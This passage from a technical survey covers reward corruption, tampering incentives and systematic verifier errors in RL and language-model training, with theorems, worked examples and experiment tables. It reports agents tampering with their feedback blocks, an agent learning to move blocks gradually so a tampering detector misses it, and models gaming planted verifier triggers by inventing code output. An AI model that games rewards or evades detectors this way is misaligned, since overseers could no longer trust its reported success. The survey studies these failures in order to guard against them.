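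The paper also considers which training methods could meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption at all. Learning from stories about human conduct could meet it, since a story can describe any situation and the agent can hear it almost anywhere. Occasional careful human evaluation could also meet it if done in a laboratory where the sensors are known to work. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case because the person's actions reveal only the value of states within easy reach. The paper gives an example in which an agent misperceives those actions in one state and stays there permanently.

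All this assumes that a reading's accuracy depends on where the agent is when it takes the reading, not on which state the reading is about. That is true of a sensor that short-circuits, but not of a success classifier that mistakes the blue pill for the red one, because that error depends on the image being classified. Running the classifier on the same recording in a laboratory gives the same wrong result. Only a source that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a detector that uses other information, counts as another observer.

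A similar question arises for mislabelled data when several people label each item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes an earlier finding that each item needs at least three informative labels. The paper's own result requires more labels, but assumes only that they are independent draws from the same distribution, not that each one is informative. Repeated verdicts from a frozen classifier would not meet that requirement.

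### Separating the question from the action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a practical training method. Their agent learns from approval, a score for how good an action is in the current situation, considering all its consequences. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that score.

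Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score, which deserves 0. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button with probability p, the average score is 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 10p when it asks about pressing, so working scores 1 higher for any p. The button adds 10p to both averages, and this inflation drops out of the expected policy gradient as any constant baseline does.

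The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback for every possible question in a given state. Uesato and colleagues themselves consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise the score for questions about that same action.

The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two physical blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can falsify its score by moving them. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return in a task with a locked door.

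| Agent | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximises reward shown by the blocks | 78 | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Standard, rewards that cannot be falsified | 6 | 14.8 |

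Judging by the last row, about 6 per cent of episodes involve accidental collisions with the blocks, so the decoupled policy gradient agent apparently had no tendency to tamper. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval, and decoupling accounted for the smaller drop from 18 to 6 per cent. An agent trained on approval doesn't plan ahead, so it tampers only when it happens to pass the blocks on its way to the apples. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested whether good judgements are still useful when sent through an unreliable channel. It did not test the effect of wrong judgements, which are the usual problem with a success classifier. All results are averages of two training runs.

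The penalty for detected tampering did not help at all. The detector had caught all the tampering in episodes from a previously trained standard agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being detected. The detector was another learned classifier that made errors on particular inputs, and the agent learned to exploit those errors during training.

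### Choosing at random among good states

Decoupled feedback requires additional information, which is not always available. Everitt and colleagues' second remedy uses only the observed reward but optimises it less aggressively. Jessica Taylor had proposed the underlying idea, quantilisation, as a safer alternative to maximising a goal that leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash.

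In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has seen every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Under the same assumptions as before (at most q corrupt states, many good states and free movement), a short derivation bounds its regret.

At least a share 1 − δ of the |S| states has a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are worthless but have readings above the threshold. The agent then chooses from at least (1 − δ)|S| states, and its probability of choosing a corrupt one is at most q / ((1 − δ)|S|). Otherwise, it earns at least δ per step. Writing c for the share of corrupt states, q/|S|, its average true reward is at least

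δ (1 − c / (1 − δ))

A higher threshold promises more reward from good states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − δ)² = c, so the best threshold is δ = 1 − √c. The average true reward is then at least (1 − √c)², and the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

If 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, c is 0.001 and the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 316 states lie above it, so the agent picks a corrupt one at most 3.2 per cent of the time, and its regret is at most 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 if 1 per cent of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10 per cent are.

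Other kinds of randomness do not give this protection. A softmax policy chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one action leads to a room that is truly worth 0.99. An agent that chose uniformly at random among the actions would end up in the shower 99 per cent of the time, and a softmax agent would end up there even more often. The quantiliser chooses between the two places rather than the 100 actions, so it picks the good room half the time.

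An agent that picks at random among high-scoring policies faces the same difficulty, since many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a more general quantiliser for environments where an agent can't stay in one place. It selects policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, and it is more likely to choose a policy whose reward comes from many states. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every policy.

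The simpler idea was tested on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
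| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantiliser did much better than the other agents when there were several goals, but its results for a single goal are odd. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they select the same two tiles, and a random choice between these should earn about 0.45. The averages of 0.133 and 0.049 are far below that, so the program must have differed from the simple definition in a way that affected these results.

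The assumption of plentiful good states is the hardest to satisfy. It is plausible for the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would admit many winning policies. But it is unlikely to hold when a task has a single success and a 0/1 reward. In the frozen classifier example, one place out of 1,001 was a true success (the red pill) and about ten others were false positives. Every threshold above 0 selects all of these places, so the quantiliser finds the red pill only about 9 per cent of the time. This is no better than going to the nearest rewarded place, which was right about 10 per cent of the time.

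### Starting from human demonstrations

A quantiliser can also choose among things that people have done. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied agents that rank human demonstrations by their observed reward and imitate only the best. If an agent imitates the top tenth, no behaviour can become more than ten times as frequent as it was in the demonstrations, so hidden harm grows at most tenfold on average. For example, if the demonstrations cause an average hidden harm of 0.01 per episode, the agent causes at most 0.1. An agent that maximises the observed reward has no such limit.

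This guarantee requires good states to be common among the demonstrations, but not in the environment as a whole. It also requires a limit on how far the observed reward can understate the true one. Without that limit, the demonstrations could contain large hidden benefits that offset equally large hidden harms, and the top tenth might include only the harms.

Carey tested the method on a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward. In pinball, an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as undesirable. The quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the misleading reward, which exploited it in all three tasks. But only one quantiliser, which imitated the top 1 per cent of demonstrations of the hopping robot, did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The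 quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour, and the observed reward added little.

### Errors that stand out from their surroundings

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) describes another solvable class of corrupt reward MDPs, which needs no additional feedback. It assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that the rewards of two states never differ by more than a known distance between those states. Corrupt readings break this rule more severely than any correct reading appears to. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they conflict with the others, then removes them one by one, starting with the worst, until no conflicts remain.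 It replaces each removed reading with the lowest value that the remaining states allow.

In the first test, an agent walks across a grid of 25 cells towards a goal in one corner, and the reward rises from 6 to 10 along the way. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. A cell at distance 1 from one of these corners has a reward of 7, so the corner's reward should lie between 6 and 8. The program rejects the 11 and substitutes 6, which happens to be the true reward. An ordinary agent went straight to a corrupt corner and collected an average true reward of 48. With the correction, the agent reached the optimum of 64, although it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. In a second test, the best route to the goal crossed a corrupt cell, which the theory does not allow for. The method still found the best policy, but needed 2.1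 times as many episodes.

The designer has to supply the distance, which is the main difficulty for a 0/1 reward because the rule then requires every success to be at least 1 away from every failure. Taking the red pill and taking the blue pill produce similar images, so a distance based on appearance would make the true reward break the rule. A distance that separated the two outcomes would already contain the distinction that the success classifier is meant to learn. Even with such a distance, the program could find an isolated error, such as one blue-pill image accepted among many rejected ones, but if the classifier accepted every blue pill, neighbouring states would have the same observed reward and there would be no conflict among them to detect.

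## Why a low average error rate does not limit the damage

The remedies for state-dependent errors need extra feedback, plentiful good states or a suitable measure of distance between states. Several theorems also limit how much reward an agent can lose when there is little error, but they measure error in different ways. Some use the largest error in any state, some the average error on a set of data, and some the total error over all of training. Others assume that the agent stays close to a policy the designer already trusts.

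### A small error in every state

Suppose the average observed reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. The simulation lemma, a standard result about agents that learn from an inaccurate model of their environment, then limits the damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its tightest form. If the model is wrong only about rewards, the return of any fixed policy changes by at most

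ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Training picks the policy with the highest observed return. That return may overstate the policy's true return by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the best policy's observed return may understate its true return by the same amount. The chosen policy's true return can therefore fall short of the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

A simple case nearly reaches this limit. Room A is worth 0.80 per step and room B 0.61, but the detector reads 0.70 in A and 0.71 in B. The agent settles in B and loses 0.19 per step. With γ = 0.9, the total loss is 1.9, and the bound for ε = 0.1 is 2.

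When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches one half. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 and a frozen classifier gives each state a fixed score between 0 and 1. If ε is below one half, every success scores above 0.5 and every failure scores below it, so a threshold of 0.5 would classify every state correctly. The bound is therefore informative only for classifiers that a 0.5 threshold would make error-free. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, one misjudged state makes ε equal to 1, however many other states it judges correctly.

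The bound suits random flips better. In the running example, ε is the detector's false positive rate of 0.20, which limits the loss to 40 per cent of the maximum. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a more general objection to uniform limits in *Correlated Proxies*. They find that in many realistic cases of agents exploiting a reward, the observed and true rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

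### A small error on the data

Nobody can check every state, so evaluators report an average error rate over a sample, such as the 200 reviewed episodes in the running example. That average applies to the policy that produced the episodes, but training then changes the policy.

The density ratio measures the change. For an outcome y, it is the probability of y under the trained policy π divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data, π_ref. The trained policy's average error is

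Σ π(y) error(y) = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y) / π_ref(y)] × error(y)

If no density ratio exceeds k, the average error grows at most k-fold. In the building with 1,001 end places, an untrained agent that ends its episodes at random meets an error about 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always goes to one false positive has a density ratio of 1,001 there. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 10 for its error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

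More generally, if false positives make up a share e of the original episodes, a policy with a density ratio of just 1/e can produce nothing but false positives. An error rate of 1 per cent therefore rules this out only if the policy makes no outcome a hundred times more frequent. Language models can easily exceed that ratio. If a model originally chose each of an answer's 20 tokens with probability one half, it wrote the whole answer about once in a million attempts. Training it to write that answer every time gives a density ratio of about a million.

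Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no clever use of the same information removes this dependence. They study methods that draw answers from a base model and choose among them with an imperfect reward model. Their measure of coverage, C, is the density ratio between a good policy and the base model, averaged over the good policy's answers. If the good policy always gives one answer that the base model gives 1 per cent of the time, C is 100. For any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case where the regret is at least

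¼ √(C × mean squared error)

The mean squared error is an average over the base model's answers, and it equals the error rate if the verdicts and the true rewards are all 0 or 1. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and C = 100, the regret in the bad case is at least 0.25, however much computation the method uses.

One common method of this kind is best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. It cannot make any answer more than N times as frequent as before, so it is safe for small N. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but outscores all the others. Best-of-N returns such an answer 0.1 per cent of the time with N = 1, 63 per cent with N = 1,000 and 99 per cent with N = 5,000. In an experiment on GSM8K, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. A 0/1 classifier avoids this particular decline if the method picks at random among the accepted answers, because the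 share of wrong answers among those accepted then does not depend on N.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that an algorithm that only maximises a learned reward generally needs data covering every policy it might adopt. A pessimistic algorithm, which marks down behaviour that the data cover poorly, needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. Pessimism would help if the classifier accepted blue pills because it had seen few of them in training, but not if the training data contained many blue pills that people had wrongly labelled as successes, because the data would then cover that behaviour well.

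### A limited total of errors over training

In another branch of theory, an adversary can make errors of any size, wherever it chooses, but only a limited number of them. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) let the adversary corrupt C episodes. Before each episode, the adversary sees the agent's policy and everything that has happened so far, and it can replace both the rewards and the way actions lead to new states. The agent does not know which episodes are corrupt or how many there are.

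The algorithm runs several learners in parallel. Learner ℓ keeps the data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If eight episodes are corrupt, learner 3 keeps data from about one of them, which its safety margins can tolerate. The learners with less data are slower but more reliable. They rule out clearly inferior actions, and the faster learners choose only from the rest.

In the worst case, regret grows like C√T + C², where T is the length of training, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound in which C no longer multiplies √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reaches √T + C, which matches a known lower bound, with an algorithm that does not need C in advance. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 episodes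 with a return of at most 1 each, so the largest possible regret is 10,000. Because the formulas leave out some factors, only the comparison between the table's values is meaningful.

| Source | Form of the bound | 50 corrupt episodes | 10,000 corrupt episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | C√T + C² | 7,500 | 101,000,000 |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | √T + C² | 2,600 | 100,000,100 |
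| Wei, Dann and Zimmert | √T + C | 150 | 10,100 |

The middle column could describe a camera that failed for an afternoon. The last column describes a frozen classifier with a single complete false positive. Wei, Dann and Zimmert count the largest error anywhere in the environment for each episode, so this classifier adds the same amount to C every time, even if the agent never goes near the error. C then grows in proportion to T, and even the best bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

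A less strict definition of the total corruption C counts only the errors the agent actually meets. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare the two definitions in a simpler setting, where the agent makes one choice per round and the true reward is a weighted sum of d features of that choice. Under the less strict definition, they give a regret of about d√T + dC over T rounds. A false positive adds nothing to C while the agent avoids it, but an agent that learns to return to it adds to C in every round, so C again grows in proportion to T. The lower bound is also proportional to dC, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on C in the worst case. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) extends the theory to true rewards that an adversary changes from round to round, and the corruption term is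 still dC.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also study a milder kind of persistent error, where the error on each action is proportional to how much worse that action is than the best one. Regret then need not grow linearly with the error. If the proportion is below 1, a bad action can never look as good as the best one. For a complete false positive, the proportion is exactly 1, just outside this range. The action is worse than a success by 1 and its error is also 1, so it looks as good as a success.

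The number of errors matters less than where they fall. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary replace the reward with any number at each of T steps, independently with probability ε, so the number of corrupt rewards grows in proportion to T. Their version of Q-learning stores the past rewards for each state and action and estimates the mean after trimming extreme values. It also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. Its error shrinks like 1/√T down to a floor proportional to √ε, and they prove that no algorithm can remove this floor.

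When ε = 0.01, trimming works because about 99 per cent of the readings in every state are correct. Trimming and majority voting both fail for a frozen classifier, even one with the same average error rate.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If errors become harmful when the policy moves away from the data, an obvious defence is to limit how far it moves. The drift penalty in language-model training does this, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a reference policy Q, it is

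KL = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. If the reference policy produces some event with probability q, the cheapest way to raise this to p costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose a false positive occurs once in 1,000 answers. Raising its probability to one half requires a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.5 ln(500) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76 nats. Making it certain requires ln(1,000) = 6.91 nats. These values grow only logarithmically as the false positive becomes rarer, so a policy can make a rare error common with a small divergence.

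A small KL divergence limits the damage. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss of true reward to 0.10. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, the largest loss possible, and no longer gives any protection. The policy that produces the false positive half the time has a divergence above 2 nats.

Training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected answers score 0, maximising this objective multiplies the probability of each accepted answer relative to each rejected one by e^(1/β). If the false positive is the only accepted answer, it makes up half of all answers at β = 0.145 and 96 per cent at β = 0.1.

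If the reference model also produces genuine successes, their probability grows by the same factor as that of the wrongly accepted answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore stays the same, however weak the penalty is. As with the less skilled red-pill agent earlier, that share is higher when genuine successes are rare, so the same verifier can be fairly safe for a competent model and harmful for a weak one. Actual training may end up further from the reference model than this optimum, for example by concentrating on one accepted answer that it happened to find early.

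### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail much more completely when rewards have no upper limit. They write the observed reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high observed reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but a true reward no better than the reference model's.

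Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, and a new policy raises this probability to 10/t. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. For t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to one in 100, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The policy behaves normally almost all the time, and the added reward comes from very rare, enormous errors.

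A 0/1 verdict cannot produce this result, because an event that happens 1 per cent of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average. To collect much undeserved reward, the policy must produce false positives often, which requires a KL divergence well above zero. Kwa and colleagues therefore recommend bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. Even with bounded rewards, though, the divergence needed can be small, as the 2.76-nat example shows.

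Their reassuring theorem does not cover 0/1 verdicts either. It states that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. But a 0/1 true reward cannot exceed 1, and a classifier's error depends on the true reward, since only failures can be false positives.

Kwa and colleagues also found that the score distributions of two existing reward models looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search found strings that scored unusually well with one of the models, but these strings were extremely unlikely under the reference model. Producing the highest-scoring string just 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. The penalty therefore strongly discourages strange strings that the model would almost never write, but only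 weakly discourages mistakes that it already makes once in 1,000 attempts.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare events

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the density ratio averaged under the trained policy, minus 1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues recommend the same divergence for learning from human preferences because it penalises poorly covered behaviour more strongly than KL does. The table compares the two divergences for a single event.

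| Probability before and after training | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 → 0.1 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 → 0.5 | 2.76 | 249 |
| 0.000001 → 0.5 | 6.21 | 250,000 |

Making the event a thousand times rarer at the start adds about 3.5 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the χ² divergence by 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to make the penalty compare two policies' occupancy measures, the discounted share of time that each policy spends in each state and action. The usual penalty compares the actions that the policies choose in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose similar actions to the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response.

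They assume that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions of the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, they prove

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [observed gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Suppose the reference policy takes the red pill in 10 per cent of episodes, and the classifier's only mistake is to accept one kind of failure that occurs in 0.1 per cent. The correlation between observed and true reward is 0.994. A policy that always produces this failure has χ² = 999, and the formula allows its true reward to fall by up to 0.33 standard deviations. The actual fall is almost exactly that, as its success rate drops from 10 per cent to zero. A policy that always takes the red pill has χ² = 9, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 2.68 standard deviations, compared with an actual gain of 3. Both policies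 have a perfect observed reward, but the penalty is much smaller for the policy that takes the red pill.

The formula guarantees nothing useful for an agent that rarely succeeds. If the reference policy takes the red pill in 0.1 per cent of episodes and the classifier accepts a blue pill in another 1 per cent, the correlation is 0.30. For a policy that always takes the red pill, the formula allows the success rate to fall by 69 standard deviations, although it could fall by only 0.03 standard deviations before reaching zero. The penalty can keep such an agent near its starting point, but it provides no information about which pill the agent should learn to take.

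Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with misleading rewards. In the traffic simulation, the observed reward was average speed, and an agent trained without a penalty raised it by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. In the gridworld, a robot meant to water tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The χ² row uses occupancy measures of states and actions, except for the chatbot.

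| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. Penalizing occupancy measures rather than actions seems to have mattered more than using χ² rather than KL. A KL penalty on state occupancy reached −10.24 in the pandemic simulation, better than any χ² version, and a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9 in the glucose simulation. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would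 have to set the strength from an estimate of r, and would probably do somewhat worse.

### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

All these guarantees treat error as a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead ask how each error changes the course of policy gradient training. They analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for a single prompt and receives exact gradients. In the simplest case, each output has a score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at the rate

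probability of the output × (its observed reward − the average observed reward)

An error is usually harmless if the output still receives less than the average reward, because training then makes that output less likely. For example, if the model already averages 0.4, a failure that scores 0.1 instead of 0 does not become more likely. This reasoning does not apply to an error that gives the best output too little reward. It also does not apply when a failure always receives 1 under a 0/1 reward, because 1 is never below average.

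Errors on very unlikely outputs are also harmless for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that training with the observed reward stays close to training with the true reward if the misjudged outputs are rare enough at the start. However, the starting probability they can have falls exponentially with training time. With reward errors of size 1, feature vectors of length 1 and an allowed difference of 0.01 between the two trained policies, the misjudged outputs can have a combined starting probability of about one in a million for one unit of training time, but only about four in 100 billion for two units. This condition is sufficient, so training may tolerate higher probabilities, but the protection does not last, and in later experiments training collapses despite a low initial false positive rate.

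Some errors even speed up learning. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, training moved almost all the probability to it and stalled there. Wrongly lowering its reward to −1 made the policy move directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is unlikely enough at the start.

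They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each rule sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while a reward given only for satisfying both taught it both. With other pairs of rules, partial rewards worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A classifier that rejects half-finished work can therefore help or hinder training, depending on what the model can already do.

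This benefit requires an output whose true reward lies between the average and the maximum. No such output exists if the true reward is always 0 or 1, but the corresponding harm can still occur, because random verdicts can give a failure a mediocre average reward. The earlier detector whose false positives were all blue pills accepted 48 per cent of blue-pill episodes and 85 per cent of red-pill episodes. Suppose an agent takes the blue pill in 10 per cent of episodes and the red pill in 0.1 per cent. By the formula above, the score for the blue pill initially rises 54 times as fast as the score for the red pill. The red pill still has the highest observed reward, but the agent may spend a long time taking the blue pill before it learns this.

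These differences help explain why a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the results of training with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of cases where a reward model scores the better answer highest, with a version that excludes mistakes on answers scoring below the language model's current average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

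## Experiments with systematic verifier errors in language-model training

A verifier with a low average error rate can still cause serious harm, but developers can't determine from the theorems which errors will cause it in practice. Egashira and colleagues investigated this by deliberately adding errors to a verifier that was otherwise always right, so they could track the true reward throughout training, which developers usually cannot do.

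### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem. Before training, both models got roughly one answer in five correct.

Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX code for opening a displayed formula, or correct answers that lacked it. A third group accepted any answer close enough to the true one, or any answer that contained a particular word. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that were correct, on 500 new problems.

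| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Always correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random flips, FPR 0.20 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random flips, FPR 0.50 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random flips, FNR 0.20 | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random flips, FNR 0.50 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
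| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

### Ideal training, delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, both error rates stay close to zero and the true reward rises as far as the model's ability allows. In a delay, the true reward lags behind but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse, it eventually falls.

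Random flips delayed learning, because the average adjustment still pointed in the right direction. Rejections based on format also delayed it, because the model first stopped using the rejected format and then learned from accurate verdicts. However, some of these runs had not caught up when training ended. OLMo, with half of its correct answers rejected at random, was still 13.5 points behind.

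The verifier that accepted near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers fell within the tolerance, so the FPR was close to 1. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Youden's index J had fallen almost to zero, although the verifier had not changed. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts the direction of learning from the sign of J, so it could not have predicted the stall from the initial error rates.

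Rewarding "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models learned to open with the word, and the reward then no longer depended on whether their reasoning was correct, though it mostly was. Much of the remaining accuracy required little learning, since sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a lower temperature, which favours its most likely words, already raised its pass@1 from 20.6 to 53.3 per cent. Despite the plateau, the "Certainly" model kept its underlying ability. It solved 90.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for the model trained with the correct verifier.

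With "python", that figure was only 4.0 per cent. The models wrote Python code for the calculation, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution, and then invented the code's output. In one example, the invented output was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training therefore reinforced guessing and displaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers.

These outcomes were similar across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

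### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that guarantee a reward, so the difference must lie in the behaviour that comes with them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a trigger t, written S_t, and average the weights A* that GRPO would give those answers if the verifier were correct:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

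If one of four answers is correct, a correct verifier would give it a weight of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage in this group is +0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problem.

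To test whether this predicts the outcome, they sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and collected short phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one of the phrases. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
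| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Correct answers often contained them, so they spread as the model improved, and eventually every answer earned a reward. Initial frequency mattered more for phrases with a negative conditional advantage. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common and had almost the same conditional advantage, but it disappeared during training and did no harm.

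Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The four examples don't fit a simple product. The product is slightly negative for "let me verify", which was harmless, and positive for the two phrases that caused plateaus. The two factors need to be considered separately, and even then the rule is approximate. The "python" verifier caused a collapse in OLMo despite a very low initial FPR, and Egashira and colleagues report that single words follow the trend less consistently than phrases. To calculate a trigger's conditional advantage, a developer would also have to know the trigger and have correct verdicts for a sample of answers.

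### When a trigger pays only some of the time

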